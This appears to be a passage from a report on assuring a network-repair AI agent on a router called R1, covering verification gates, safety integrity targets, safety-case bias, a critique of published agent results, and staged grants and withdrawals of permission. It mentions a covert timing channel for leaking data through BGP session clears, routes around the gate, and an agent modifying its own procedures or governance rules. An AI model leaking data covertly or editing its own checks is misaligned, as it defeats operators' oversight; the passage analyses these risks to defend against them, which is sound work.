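C3 cannot be verified to the same standard as C4. A program can check C4 by looking up whether a record exists, but checking C3 means judging whether the meaning of a message reveals R1's topology. For example, the alert "eth12 to A is down, traffic now leaves through B" contains no line of configuration, yet a reader can learn from it how three routers connect.

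The rule for C3 avoids most of this problem by restricting destinations regardless of content. The problem returns when a destination may receive some kinds of data but not others. Suppose an outside ticketing service may see alerts but not configuration. The agent sends it 10,000 alerts a year, one in 100 would include some configuration, and a filter catches 99% of those. On average, one leak gets through each year. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) argues that in cloud infrastructure, too, a gate can enforce the approval procedure exactly, but judgements about meaning remain probabilistic.

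Data can also leave without any message. A BGP peer notices when R1's agent clears their session, so an attacker who controlled the AI model's answers could leak a secret by timing the clears. The rate limits make this very slow, but a list of destinations does not prevent it.

### Three views of what is enough

Some engineers would accept the agent once they had a proof of the gate. Their best argument is that a proof, unlike any amount of sampling, covers proposals nobody has thought of, including an attacker's, and stays valid when the AI model changes. But the proof holds only if its assumptions do. Bilal and colleagues write in their survey that even a sound gate guarantees only the properties it checks, and that it may still fail because of stale data, a state missing from its model or a command that the device carries out wrongly.

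A sound gate may also prevent an agent from doing much useful work. Dantas and colleagues cite an experiment that blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but fewer than 5% of tasks were completed both safely and correctly in most settings. They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of the nine main claims in their field, so such figures could change substantially.

A second group would set a numerical target. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The measure depends on how often the system has to act. PR electronics, which makes industrial signal devices, puts the boundary between low and high demand at one demand a year. R1's gate may face 20 proposals an hour, so the hourly figures apply:

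| Level | Low demand: chance of failing when needed | High demand: dangerous failures per hour | Chance of at least one on R1 in ten years, at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 to 10 in a million | 58% |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 to 10 in 10 million | 8.4% |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 10 in 100 million | 0.87% |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 10 in a billion | 0.09% |

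A 1% chance of any violation in ten years is a rate of about 1.1 violations per 10 million hours, slightly too high for SIL 3. If the 1% has to cover 1,000 routers together, each router's rate has to be about one-ninth of the lowest rate in the SIL 4 range.

Setting a target requires someone to state in advance how much risk is acceptable. The target covers every cause of failure, from a bug to a mislabelled cable. It limits the chance that the reasons for believing a "never" rule holds are wrong, but doesn't permit the agent to break the rule a few times. Showing that the agent meets the target is difficult. The hourly figures suit parts that wear out at random, but a bug in a gate is not random in that sense. Pilz's *IEC 62061* applies these figures to random hardware failures under a related standard for machinery.

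The third view relies on careful engineering and a gradual release. IEC 61508 itself depends largely on prescribed development methods to control software faults. The strongest argument for a gradual release is that real networks have problems that no proof or test plan covers, and it is better to find them on one router with an engineer watching. But a violation that would happen once in ten years would probably not show up in a six-month trial, and careful engineers still make mistakes.

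R1 needs a proof first, because only a proof covers an attacker who chooses the proposals. Measurements are most useful for checking the proof's assumptions, for example by estimating how often the network model is wrong. A gradual release then limits the damage from anything the proof and measurements missed, but it cannot replace either of them.

### Do assurance cases confirm what their authors believe?

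In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Hawkins recounts that Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review of the accident, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and called it "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

Critics argue that safety cases in general are prone to confirmation bias, because whoever writes one starts from the conclusion that the system is safe, looks for support and tends to pass over whatever does not fit. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the best known of these critics. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias. MIT's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* adds that people can spend their time writing elaborate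 arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe.

Defenders of safety cases point out that Haddon-Cave also concluded that the Nimrod would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with skill and care. Hawkins proposes that authors look for challenges after each step of the argument, and that independent reviewers examine the result. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a counter-case, a full assurance case for the opposite conclusion. In a mailing-list discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, one safety engineer doubts that the format is to blame. The engineer's reason is that companies present the same arguments for the same equipment under rules that require safety cases and under civil aviation rules that do not.

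The evidence does not settle the dispute over safety cases. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry and that evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, even though they work in the field. They add that most other safety methods have not been shown to work either, so the useful comparison is with alternatives such as detailed standards that prescribe what engineers must do.

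The objection is a good reason not to let the builder of R1's agent write the only case. The operator could give an outside engineer the same access as the builder and enough time to argue that the agent will lock everyone out within a year. If the engineer finds nothing, the operator has learned more than from another page of supporting evidence, though the result still depends on the engineer's skill.

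### Microsoft's claim about its network agents

The most relevant claim from a live network is in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026). Malik works in Microsoft's Azure Networking group and describes AI agents that diagnose and repair faults in a large cloud network. The agents resolve over 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without human help, in minutes instead of hours. Fewer than 5% of their repairs were unnecessary, and none of those had a visible effect on customers. Malik also reports no critical incidents and no action that exceeded its predicted "blast radius", the set of devices and services it could affect.

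A reader would need the following to accept this as evidence that the agents never break a hard constraint:

| What a reader needs | What Malik gives |
|---|---|
| The number of actions of each type | Percentages without totals |
| How long the agents ran, and on how many devices | "Multiple months", in a network that serves millions of customers |
| How many forbidden proposals the agents made, and how many the safety layer refused | No figures |
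| What counts as a critical incident | No definition |
| How anyone measured an action's real reach | No method |
| Who checked the results | No checker from outside the project |
| Which models and rules changed along the way | No list |

The totals matter because 500 clean actions are consistent with a violation rate of up to 0.6%, while 500,000 would lower that limit to 6 in a million. The count of forbidden proposals matters just as much, because the safety layer had nothing to stop if the agents never proposed anything forbidden. Bilal and colleagues recommend reporting safety events with both the count and the exposure, and giving a cautious range for rare events instead of claiming zero risk.

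Malik writes that the safety framework kept potentially harmful actions from reaching production "without appropriate verification". That would still be true if a harmful action passed verification and reached production. The system predicts an action's blast radius from data on the network's layout. If someone later measured the actual blast radius using the same data, a link missing from that data would be left out of both the prediction and the measurement, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

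The paper is good evidence that such agents can run in a large production network and fix familiar faults quickly. It is weak evidence that they never violate hard constraints, because a company could have published the same results even if its agents had broken a few constraints without anyone noticing. Malik lists formal proof of the agents' safety properties as future work. Microsoft may have all the missing figures, and publishing them would change this assessment.

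### From dry run to wider permission

Malik gives agents more authority in levels from 0 (the agent advises and a person acts) to 4 (the agent improves its own procedures). Promotion depends on success rate, repair time, unnecessary actions, rollbacks and how often people override the agent. These are sensible measures of repair quality, but none counts violations or forbidden proposals, so an agent could reach level 4 without anyone having tested its prohibitions. Bilal and colleagues propose a template in which each level of authority specifies the permitted tools and the required evidence, checks and rollback. Nobody has yet tested the template as a whole.

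On R1, each new permission should depend on evidence about the constraints that it puts at risk:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Propose actions, with the executor disconnected | The proofs, the full list of proposals and the fault-injection runs, all without a violation |
| Approved actions | Clear counters and refresh routes after an engineer agrees | A month in which a separately written checker agrees with every decision by the gate; a finished search for routes around it |
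| Low risk | Do the same without asking | A matching approval for every command in R1's log; a refusal of every scheduled forbidden proposal |
| Medium risk | Also clear BGP sessions and toggle customer ports | An independent audit with new tests; port readings that agree with a second source |
| Internal paths | Also toggle ports between routers, and change OSPF costs with approval | About 60,000 replayed changes without a dangerous mistake |
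| More routers | Do the same elsewhere | A shared limit on shutdowns by all agents; a checked inventory for each router |

R1 may never reach the fifth stage, and the agent can still be useful without it.

A dry run tests the gate on R1's real data but carries out none of the agent's proposals. If the model proposed shutting all 48 ports in turn, every port would stay up, so the gate would never reach the limit of 40. The operator therefore needs the emulated network to test sequences like this.

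Bilal and colleagues warn that people who review one routine request after another start to approve them without much thought, so an engineer's approval is poor evidence that an action was safe. Engineers can also get out of practice when the system works correctly for a long time, so Bilal and colleagues suggest that they regularly practice doing the work by hand.

### Findings that withdraw permission

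Malik's system demotes an agent automatically when its failure rate for one type of incident passes a threshold, and a jump in the overall rate can return the whole system to giving advice. A threshold makes sense for failed repairs. For a hard constraint, one case is enough:

| Finding | What the agent may still do | Before permission returns |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's action made a login fail | Nothing; the operator disables its account | Engineers find the cause and repeat all the evidence for C1 |
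| R1 logged a change that the gate did not approve | Nothing | They find and close the route |
| The gate allowed a forbidden proposal, even a harmless one | Dry run | They fix the gate, repeat the proofs and replay its past decisions |
| The protected list does not match the cabling | Dry run | They correct the list and review every action since the last match |
| The network model missed a path change | Everything that cannot move internal paths | They correct the model and test it on fresh changes |

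The system can withdraw permission automatically, but a person should decide when to restore it. Smith and Pai forbid the agent even to suggest or draft changes to its own governance rules. They require the operator to review those rules before the first deployment, after any significant change to the agent's capabilities, and after any incident in which its actions had unintended consequences. They also recommend a yearly review. Under these requirements, R1's agent could not take Malik's final step if the procedures it improved included its action registry or the gate.

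### Which checks to repeat after a change

An assurance case goes out of date when the system changes. According to *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, many engineers struggle to keep cases current because they have no methodical way to trace how a change affects the argument. The four parts of the C1 case provide one:

| Change | Parts of the C1 case to reopen | Checks to repeat | Meanwhile |
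|---|---|---|---|
| New AI model or prompt | None | Malformed answers; a sample of proposals, to see how often the gate refuses them and whether the repairs still help | Dry run |
| New rules or a new gate | The gate applies the rule; also whether the rule is right, if its meaning changed | Proofs, all proposals, planted errors and the comparison with the auditor's rules | Dry run |
| New router software | Nothing goes around the gate; the data is true | Accounts, services and access rules on R1; a write by each route; port readings; replays on the new version | Dry run |
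| New link, peer or management port | The data is true; also whether the rule is right, if logins now depend on something else | Protected list against the cabling; a real login; path predictions, including for each single link failure | No toggles, session clears or cost changes |

A new AI model does not reopen any part of the C1 case, because none of the four parts assumes that the model behaves well. The whole-agent tests still start again from zero. A new supplier also reopens C3, because R1's data then goes to a different company.

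The operator can build these checks into the gate. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes that an agent's control system decide again whether each component may do its task, both before every execution and after a retry, a switch of component or a change of policy version. The proposal is a specification, not a working product. For R1, the assurance case could include hashes of the approved model settings, rules, gate, router software and network plan. If any hash no longer matched, the gate would switch to dry-run mode until an engineer had repeated the listed checks. An AI service can change its model without telling its customers, so this works for the model only if the supplier offers fixed versions.

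The network plan should list every link that is supposed to exist, whether or not it is up. Otherwise every cut cable would stop the agent just when R1 needed a repair. The gate already reads the current state of each port before it decides. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) goes further by linking claims to live measurements, and tries this on a government system for evaluating tenders. On R1, a failed login attempt at lo0 could then mark the C1 claim as doubtful within a second, and the agent would lose its permissions without anyone having to review the document first.
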